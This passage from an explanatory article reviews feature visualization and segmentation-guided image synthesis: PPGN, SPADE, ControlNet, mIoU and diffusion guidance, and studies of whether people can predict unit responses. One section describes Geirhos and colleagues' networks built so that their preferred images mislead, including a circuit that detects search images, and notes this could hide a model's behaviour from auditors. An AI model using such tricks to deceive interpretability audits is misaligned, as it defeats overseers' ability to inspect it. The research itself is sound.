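| Image | Sky | Grass | Person | Average over pixels | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.110 | −1.03 |
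| Field with a person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.113 | −0.24 |

The empty field scores higher when every pixel counts equally. By this stage the missing person accounts for more than half of the remaining loss, but adding the person would still raise the loss elsewhere by slightly more than it would reduce it. The earlier search also left the bird off the branch, but for a different reason. Here the network correctly assigns a low probability to "person", but the objective gives that error little weight.

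The last column averages within each category first and then across categories:

$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\, m_i = c} \log s_{i,c}(x),$$

where $C$ is the number of categories in the map and $N_c$ is the number of pixels that belong to category $c$. Each person pixel now counts 25 times as much as a sky pixel, and the image with the person scores much higher.

This matters for ordinary scenes too. Background categories such as sky, wall and road fill 61% of ADE20K's pixels. The 115 object categories together fill 32%, an average of less than 0.3% each.

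But equal weighting would give a stray speck of 20 pixels labelled "dog" as much weight as the whole sky. Maps do contain such errors. When ADE20K's annotator labelled 61 of the photographs again six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Some outlines had moved, some objects had a different name, and some small objects were missing from one of the two versions. A compromise is to weight each category by the square root of its area. The person would then get about 9% of the weight, instead of 2% with weighting by area or 33% with equal weighting.

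### How precisely can the code place things?

Even with good weights, the generator may be unable to draw the required outlines. The best evidence comes from PPGN's experiments with inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues hid a 100-by-100-pixel square, about a fifth of the image, and gave PPGN the photograph's class, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". At each step, they kept the generated pixels inside the square and restored the real photograph everywhere else before the classifier processed the picture.

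PPGN tended to fill the hole with the right kind of content, but the edges often didn't line up with the surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the code coming from CaffeNet's fc6 layer, which mostly records the global structure of objects and not local detail. That is plausible, but this first version doesn't test it properly, because the objective never directly rewarded a smooth join. The search was maximising the class score, and a volcano with a visible seam may still score highly.

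A second version is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues added a term that penalises the difference between the generated picture and the real one outside the hole:

$$\lVert (1 - M) \odot x_{\text{real}} - (1 - M) \odot x \rVert^2.$$

Here $M$ is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The join improved, so the objective had been part of the problem. However, the details still sometimes failed to match, even though the objective now rewarded a match. Photoshop's automatic fill, which works from similar patches elsewhere in the photograph, often matched the local details better, while PPGN was often better at completing an object, such as a bird or a pepper.

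For a segmentation map, this suggests that an fc6 code can put a building roughly in the middle but may struggle with the exact line of its roof. One could measure this without running a search. Take a photograph, pass it through the encoder and the generator, and segment both the original and the reconstruction. If the building's outline has moved by ten pixels in the reconstruction, a search over the same code will probably have trouble placing it more accurately. (This isn't a strict limit, since some other code might do better.)

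### Training a generator to read maps

If the aim is just a good picture with a given layout, it is easier to train a generator that takes the map as its input. The best-known early example is SPADE, which Park, Liu and colleagues trained on pairs of maps and photographs (*Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, 2019). Once trained, it produces each image in a single pass, without a search or gradients.

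Park and colleagues' main idea concerns normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Earlier generators passed the map through convolutions and then normalised the result, which can erase the information in the map. If the first layer outputs 5 everywhere for an all-sky map and 2 everywhere for an all-grass map, subtracting the mean leaves zeros in both cases. They showed that pix2pixHD, the leading generator at the time, produced identical pictures from two such uniform maps.

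SPADE normalises only the activations of the picture being generated, and then uses the map to rescale and shift them:

$$\gamma_{c,y,x}(m) \, \frac{h_{c,y,x} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_{c,y,x}(m).$$

In this formula, $h_{c,y,x}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(y, x)$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. A small two-layer network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the map separately for each position, so sky and grass areas get different adjustments. The generator applies these adjustments at every scale, from coarse to fine. Changing the random input vector produces different pictures from the same map.

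ControlNet (2023) applies the same general approach to diffusion models. It keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trains an additional network that feeds in a map of depth, outlines or categories. Each kind of map needs its own training.

### Mean intersection over union

To measure how well such pictures match their maps, researchers run a segmentation network on each picture and compare its output with the requested map. The simplest measure is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right category. Like the unweighted objective, it is biased towards large regions.

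The usual alternative is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each category, take the pixels that have this category in both maps and divide by those that have it in at least one of them. Then average over the categories. In the invented scene, suppose the network labels the empty field as 50% sky and 50% grass:

- For sky, both maps agree exactly, so the score is 1.
- For grass, the overlap is 48% of the image and the union is 50%, which gives 0.96.
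- For the person, there is no overlap, so the score is 0.

The average is 0.65, although 98% of the pixels are right. If, in the other picture, the network finds three quarters of the person but also labels a strip of grass covering 0.5% of the image as person, the score for the person is $1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6$. The mIoU rises to 0.86, while pixel accuracy rises only from 98% to 99%.

Park and colleagues report these mIoU scores, in per cent. CRN is another earlier generator, and the last column shows how often people preferred SPADE's picture to pix2pixHD's.

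| Maps from | SPADE | pix2pixHD | CRN | Preferred SPADE to pix2pixHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff (varied scenes, 182 categories) | 35.2 | 14.6 | 23.7 | 87% |
| ADE20K | 38.5 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 84% |
| ADE20K, outdoor scenes only | 30.8 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 79% |
| Cityscapes (German streets) | 62.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 54% |

(The paper also gives SPADE's COCO-Stuff score as 37.4 in one place.) The human judgements provide a check that doesn't depend on a segmentation network. Workers saw a map and two pictures and chose the picture that looked more like a photograph of that layout. There were 500 questions per dataset, each answered five times. The workers' preferences agree with the scores, as SPADE is far ahead on the varied scenes and both measures are close on Cityscapes.

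Segmentation networks make many mistakes even on real photographs, so a score of 38.5 may be better than it sounds. The best network in the ADE20K team's first experiments scored 34.9 on real validation photographs, but Park and colleagues used a different network, UperNet101, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The right comparison would be with UperNet101's score on the real photographs that belong to the same maps. If that were 42, for example, SPADE's pictures would be nearly as easy to segment as photographs.

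A method with a good mIoU also doesn't necessarily produce realistic images, or vice versa. A method called SIMS assembles images from pieces of real photographs. On Cityscapes, its images had the best score for resembling real photographs as a set but the lowest mIoU, 47.2. SIMS can only use the pieces in its collection, so it often pastes in objects that don't fit the requested shape.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a segmentation network

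With diffusion models, researchers returned to gradient methods for this problem. *The Swiss Army Knife for Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) trains a segmentation network on noisy images, as classifier guidance does with a classifier. The gradient of the network's error against the desired map steers each denoising step.

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, use an existing segmentation network instead, and give it the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. If $\epsilon$ is the noise that the model predicts in the current image $z_t$, this estimate is

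$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The gradient of the segmentation network's loss $\ell$ against the map $m$ then corrects the predicted noise:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + s(t)\, \nabla_{z_t}\, \ell\big(m, f(\hat{z}_0)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the segmentation network and $s(t)$ is the strength of the guidance at step $t$. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so its decoder must first turn $\hat{z}_0$ into pixels. The gradient therefore passes back through the segmentation network, the decoder and the diffusion model itself. DGN-AM also passes gradients back through a generator, but here the generator is far better and a new correction is made at every noise level.

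The first results often contained strange artefacts. Reducing the strength did not reliably help, because sometimes no setting gave both a natural picture and a good match. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the guide discards too much information for its gradient to point towards natural images. A segmentation map does discard a lot, including colour, texture and lighting. They therefore repeat each step several times, as Shirahama and colleagues also do, to give the diffusion model more chances to reconcile the layout with a natural picture. In their example with a segmentation map, the picture becomes more coherent as the number of repeats goes from one to four to ten, but ten repeats take about ten times as much computation.

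Bansal and colleagues also describe a stronger correction for cases where the picture looks natural but doesn't match the condition. It adjusts the clean estimate directly for several steps until it fits the condition, then converts the change into a correction of the predicted noise. These steps take less compute because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the diffusion model. But they are close to an unconstrained pixel search, so the risk of fooling patterns is probably higher. For Stable Diffusion, they found the first correction sufficient and left this one out.

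In the segmentation examples, a text prompt describes the content and a map sets the layout. Bansal and colleagues also show images made from the same prompts without the map, which serve as a control. If the subject appears in the required region only when the map is used, the segmentation network's gradient put it there. The subject's presence alone is weaker evidence of the gradient's effect, because the prompt would have produced the subject anyway.

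Researchers were still building on this method in 2025. *Guiding Diffusion with Deep Geometric Moments* (2025) reports that the method worked better in early trials than other ways of guiding a diffusion model, though it needed more computation. The paper uses segmentation maps as one of its baselines, along with a depth version of ControlNet, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its own guide is a list of 256 numbers that a network trained for image classification computes from an image. The guidance minimises the squared difference between the generated picture's numbers and the target's, with ten repeats per step. Because the target is a compact description of a whole image rather than a label for each pixel, this is closer to matching a feature vector than to following a map.

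### Which pictures tell us about the segmentation network?

SPADE and ControlNet don't use a segmentation network while they make a picture. UperNet101 only scores SPADE's finished pictures, so replacing it with another network would change the scores but not the pictures. The buildings in those pictures show what SPADE's generator learned from its training pairs, and can't be used to find out what UperNet101 classifies as a building.

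In one case the generator was less separate from a segmentation network. Park and colleagues also collected 41,000 landscape photographs from Flickr, kept 1,000 for validation and trained SPADE on the rest. To avoid annotating the photographs by hand, they produced the maps with a segmentation network, DeepLabV2. The generator may have learned some of DeepLabV2's mistakes. If DeepLabV2 often labels fog as water, the generator might sometimes draw fog where the map is labelled water. Even then, the generator would only indirectly reflect how DeepLabV2 labelled photographs, because it never searches for images that DeepLabV2 would label to match the map.

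With a gradient method, replacing the segmentation network changes the picture, so the picture can help show what the network requires before it assigns a category. For instance, if the "building" region fills with rows of windows and no walls or roof, windows may be enough for the network to label a region "building". One could check this by pasting windows onto a photograph of a hillside and segmenting the result. A map with grass above sky could show how far the network relies on position. The network might give a clear patch of grass a low probability of being grass just because it is near the top, which a picture from SPADE could not reveal.

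The same dependence makes it circular to score a guided picture with the network that guided it, because the search spent hundreds of steps raising that network's probabilities. A high mIoU from that network shows that the search succeeded, but a fooling image could get the same score. Park and colleagues' scores on the human-labelled maps don't have this problem, because SPADE's training did not use the scoring networks' gradients.

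For guided pictures, a second segmentation network can do the scoring, ideally one with a different design and different training data. It should score real photographs with similar layouts too. Here is an invented set of mIoU scores:

| Picture | Guiding network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph with this layout | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Guided picture A | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Guided picture B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

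The guiding network's scores don't distinguish A from B. Both score higher than the photograph, which is a warning sign because a synthesised image shouldn't normally be easier to segment than a real one. The second network finds the layout in A about as well as in the photograph, so A probably matches the map.

A person needs to look at B. If people can't find the building either, B is a fooling image, and the score of 0.85 reflects a weakness in the guiding network. If people see the building clearly, the second network may just be bad at segmenting synthetic pictures. If both networks learned from the same labelled photographs, they could also make the same mistake, such as treating any grid of windows as a building, so A would be worth checking by eye even though they agree on it.

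## Do these images show the network or the image generator?

An image can meet all its targets and still contain details that none of them require. A generator trained on photographs will tend to put grass under a lawn mower and a branch under a bird, because photographs usually show them together. The target network may not respond to the grass or the branch.

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues described DGN-AM's images as the most realistic-looking to date, "and thus interpretable". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare the generator to a painter who can faithfully portray whatever the target network has learned, even if people can't recognise it. But they warn that a powerful prior may make misleading images more likely, since any detail could come from the prior, the network or both.

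### How irrelevant details get in

Zhou and colleagues treat the two positions as ends of a trade-off. Maximising the activation alone can push the search towards noise, while insisting on natural images gives generic pictures that ignore the unit. They therefore look for a whole distribution of images, $q$, that reaches a chosen average activation while differing as little as possible from the distribution of natural images, $p$. The solution is

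$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Like PPGN's formula, this multiplies a prior by a condition.

The formula makes it easy to see how irrelevant details get in. Suppose a unit responds to birds and ignores branches, and 60% of bird photographs happen to include a branch. With invented figures and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Image | Share of natural images | Activation | $p\,e^{\beta a}$ | Share of generated images |
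|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | 6% | 10 | 8.9 | 56.6% |
| Bird elsewhere | 4% | 10 | 5.9 | 37.7% |
| No bird | 90% | 0 | 0.9 | 5.7% |

Of the generated images with a bird, 60% show a branch, the same share as in the photographs, so the unit has not made branches more common. If a branch raised the activation from 10 to 12, the share would be 80%. A branch is therefore evidence about the unit only if it appears more often than the generator would draw it anyway. A search for the single best image can't reveal this difference, because the bird on a branch scores highest in both cases.

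Evaluating the 2016 argument about the lawn mower's grass therefore also requires knowing how often the generator produces grass around lawn mowers when nothing rewards it for doing so.

Methods that don't use a generator can still have this problem. If the reference photographs for a beak unit often show grass, Görgün and colleagues' matching method will add grass to the synthesised image too. They therefore weight each activation in the earlier layers by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, so that grass should have little effect. This correction is sensible, but it depends on how accurate those estimates are.

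### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2016 whether DGN-AM's generator imposes its own preferences. They trained three new versions of CaffeNet, each on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered ones:

- For the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put these back together in random order.
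- For the second, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green.
- For the third, they blurred the photographs.

They then searched for preferred images with the same generator as before. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out textures. In the 2016 supplement, the team concludes that the prior is "not so strong that it always generates beautiful images". The survey suggests that preferred images could reveal a programming error that swaps the colour channels before images reach a network, which the network's accuracy may not reveal.

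These tests rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the generator makes everything look like a normal photograph whatever the network has learned. They don't show that every detail comes from the network. Each network was trained to tell altered photographs from ordinary ones, so training rewarded it for responding to the alteration itself. A strong response in the network can evidently override the generator's biases. The branch is a harder case because it doesn't affect the bird unit's activation, so even a weak bias in the generator determines what appears.

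One could test that case by training a network on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, so that grass does not help predict the class. If DGN-AM's images for the "lawn mower" unit still contained grass, the grass would probably have come from the generator.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked why the images for some units show fragments, such as patches of dog fur, instead of a complete object. For five such classes, they moved the photographs that showed a typical full view of the object into a new class. They then trained a network on all 1,005 classes, and the images for the new units showed whole school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The generator could therefore draw whole objects, so their absence from the earlier images probably reflected what the original units had learned.

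The training photographs support this explanation, though not perfectly. Full views made up only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terrier photographs, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, whose synthesised images do show whole objects. But cups and joysticks had nearly the same share, 18% and 19%, and the synthesised images show fragments of cups but whole joysticks, so something else must matter too.

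The generator also has weaknesses. In a comparison with an older method, DGN-AM did poorly on the faces of people and animals, so a missing face in one of its images is weak evidence that the unit ignores faces.

Images synthesised to excite a network's neurons can be recognisable even when the network classifies photographs poorly. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of CaffeNet on a tenth of ImageNet, and it classified only 20.2% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network. The images synthesised for it were worse than those for the fully trained network, but people could still recognise them.

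### Networks built to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether preferred images are reliable even when made without a generator. They used the standard method from *Feature Visualization*, so their results concern activation maximisation itself.

They began by building networks that give misleading images on purpose. One of their examples is a new unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose preferred image shows a doughnut. It uses an existing feather unit $F$, an existing doughnut unit $D$ and a small detector $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a search. In symbols, the circuit amounts to

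$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a search, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and the gradient comes only from the doughnut unit. The detector's job is easy because the search starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. It was right 99.49% of the time on new images.

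Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to rearrange the preferred images of GoogLeNet's whole last layer and to make units show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no detector. It adds a term to a unit's output that stays at zero for photographs and becomes active only when the activation is higher than any photograph produces. Searches for a preferred image usually reach such levels. In a 50-layer ResNet, this method gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same preferred image without changing the network's accuracy.

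Geirhos and colleagues present these networks as a proof of concept. A company might conceivably hide a model's behaviour from an auditor this way, but most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with. The team therefore designed a separate check for ordinary networks, based on the idea that a good preferred image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the "cat" unit as photographs of cats do.

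For each layer of an unmodified GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the activations for a class's preferred image and those for photographs of the class. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the preferred image for "cat" than to photographs of pizzas. They conclude that such images do not explain how networks process natural images.

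I would expect images from a good generator to score higher on this check, since they look more like photographs throughout.

That would not show where their details come from. An ordinary photograph of a cat on a sofa would score about 1 even if the "cat" unit ignores sofas. Görgün and colleagues' images might also score well, but their method directly rewards images for producing activations in the earlier layers similar to those of photographs, so a high score would be partly circular. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check doesn't guarantee that a method is trustworthy.

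They also prove a limit on what we can learn from extreme images. Suppose we know only which images activate a unit most and least, and that those activations are, say, 20 and 0. Guessing 10 for every other image is never wrong by more than 10. If the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, there is another with the same two extreme images whose responses to other images differ enough to rule out such a guarantee. They get similar negative results under stronger assumptions, such as that the function always rises, and positive results only for very simple functions.

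The proof is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how much people learn from such images about typical units, and it doesn't cover methods that sample many images at different activations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that preferred images are useful for exploring a network, but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis or audit somebody else's model. They advise researchers to combine the images with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit, but add that people can manipulate that kind of evidence too.

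### Can people predict a unit's response?

If misleading details are a serious problem, people who study preferred images should make poor predictions about new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in two laboratory experiments, with ten and 23 participants, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw synthetic or photographic example images for a channel of GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, the team used photographs with extremely high and extremely low activations.

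People can choose correctly in this task without knowing which part of the photograph matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked 323 people online which copy would activate the channel more. The two lead researchers also did the task. Guessing is right 50% of the time in both tasks.

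| Experiment | Examples shown | Photographs | Synthetic images | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph, 10 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Choosing a photograph, 23 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 91% | 72% | – |
| Choosing a photograph, 23 people | 1 strongest | 73% | about 65% | – |
| Choosing a covered version, online | 9 strongest | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

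Synthetic images clearly helped in the first task, but photographs helped more. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear images gave only slightly better results than random ones. Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images.

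In the second task, synthetic images helped participants no more than photographs did, and neither helped much. Synthetic images should have had an advantage, because their supporters claim that they isolate what causes a response. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gets 63% without any examples. The researchers scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

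In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network, and newer networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

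They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance fell almost to chance with synthetic examples, and also fell sharply with photographic examples. People had therefore learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses without understanding much about the rest of its behaviour.

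All three studies used images made without a generator, so they don't show whether DGN-AM's or a diffusion model's images would do better. The task with covered photographs would be a good way to find out. If a generator keeps adding branches to the images for a bird unit, people will probably expect, wrongly, that covering a branch lowers the unit's activation.

Photographs are also an imperfect standard. Zhou and colleagues point out that when images are selected by a threshold, most only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. In a simulation with a simple two-dimensional distribution, a threshold distorted the original distribution more than their gradual weighting did at the same average activation.

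The evaluations in several recent papers don't test whether the images show the network or the generator. Zhou and colleagues' raters judged how clearly a set of images conveyed a shared concept, and guided diffusion scored much higher than the alternatives. But a generator could make a set look consistent by adding the same irrelevant background to every image. Görgün and colleagues report user studies of interpretability, along with automatic scores for classification accuracy and similarity to real photographs. Realistic details can raise the similarity score whether or not they affect the unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* relies on visual inspection, on the grounds that there is still no accepted measure of human interpretability.

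Cost is one reason to want an automatic measure. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human performance. They also tried two simple measures themselves, based on how concentrated a unit's activations are within an image and how rarely it activates, but neither predicted which units people find easy.

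### Four checks for images with several targets

When an image has several targets, a detail could come from any one of them, from a combination, from a text prompt or from the generator. Four checks help to separate these possibilities:

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Report every target's activation | One target dominates, or an activation lies far outside its normal range |
| Remove one condition at a time | A detail does not depend on the condition that supposedly produced it |
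| Repeat with another generator | The first generator added the detail, or could not draw an important one |
| Edit real photographs | The detail has no effect on the target network in ordinary images |

The activations are most useful when compared with the values that photographs produce, since units differ in their ranges. A value far above that of any photograph is also a warning, because Geirhos and colleagues' second manipulation takes effect in that range. The equivalent measure is the probability of each word for a sentence, and the score for each category for a segmentation map. The category scores should preferably come from a second network, since scoring with the network that guided the synthesis would be circular.

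To find out what each condition contributes, one can repeat the search without it, from the same starting code. Here is how this might look for the castle on fire, with invented activations:

| Units maximised | Castle | Candles | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle and candles | 18 | 17 | A castle in flames |
| Castle only | 24 | 3 | A castle without flames |
| Candles only | 2 | 25 | A candle on a table |

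In this example, the flames depend on the "candles" unit. If the castle-only picture had also shown flames, they could have come from the "castle" unit or the generator. Each search has to be repeated from several starting codes, because a detail can appear or disappear by chance.

Removing one condition at a time can miss the cause of a detail that two conditions each produce on their own. If a text prompt also mentions fire, the flames remain after removing either the prompt or the "candles" unit, and disappear only after removing both. Testing every combination avoids this, but three conditions already require eight searches.

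A second generator is most informative if it was trained on different photographs. Two generators trained on ImageNet may both put grass under lawn mowers, so their agreement would prove little. Searching without any generator also helps, even if the result is harder to read. When a detail appears with only one generator, the other may be unable to draw it, as DGN-AM often is with faces. But if the second image activates every target just as strongly without the detail, the detail isn't needed to activate them.

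Testing with edited photographs avoids using the generator, as when Nguyen and colleagues removed the bird from its branch. Some of the photographs should activate the target neurons only moderately, since a result that holds at extreme activations may not hold at others. If the target neurons are in a brain, their responses to the edited photographs have to be recorded.

When an image has several target units, measuring all of them after each edit can show whether one feature excites more than one unit. For example, one could add flames to photographs of castles and measure the "castle" and "candles" units. If only the "candles" unit's activation rises, the burning castle combines two separate sources of activation. If the "castle" unit's activation rises too, the network treats flames as evidence for a castle. The two units' activations in the original image could not have shown this.
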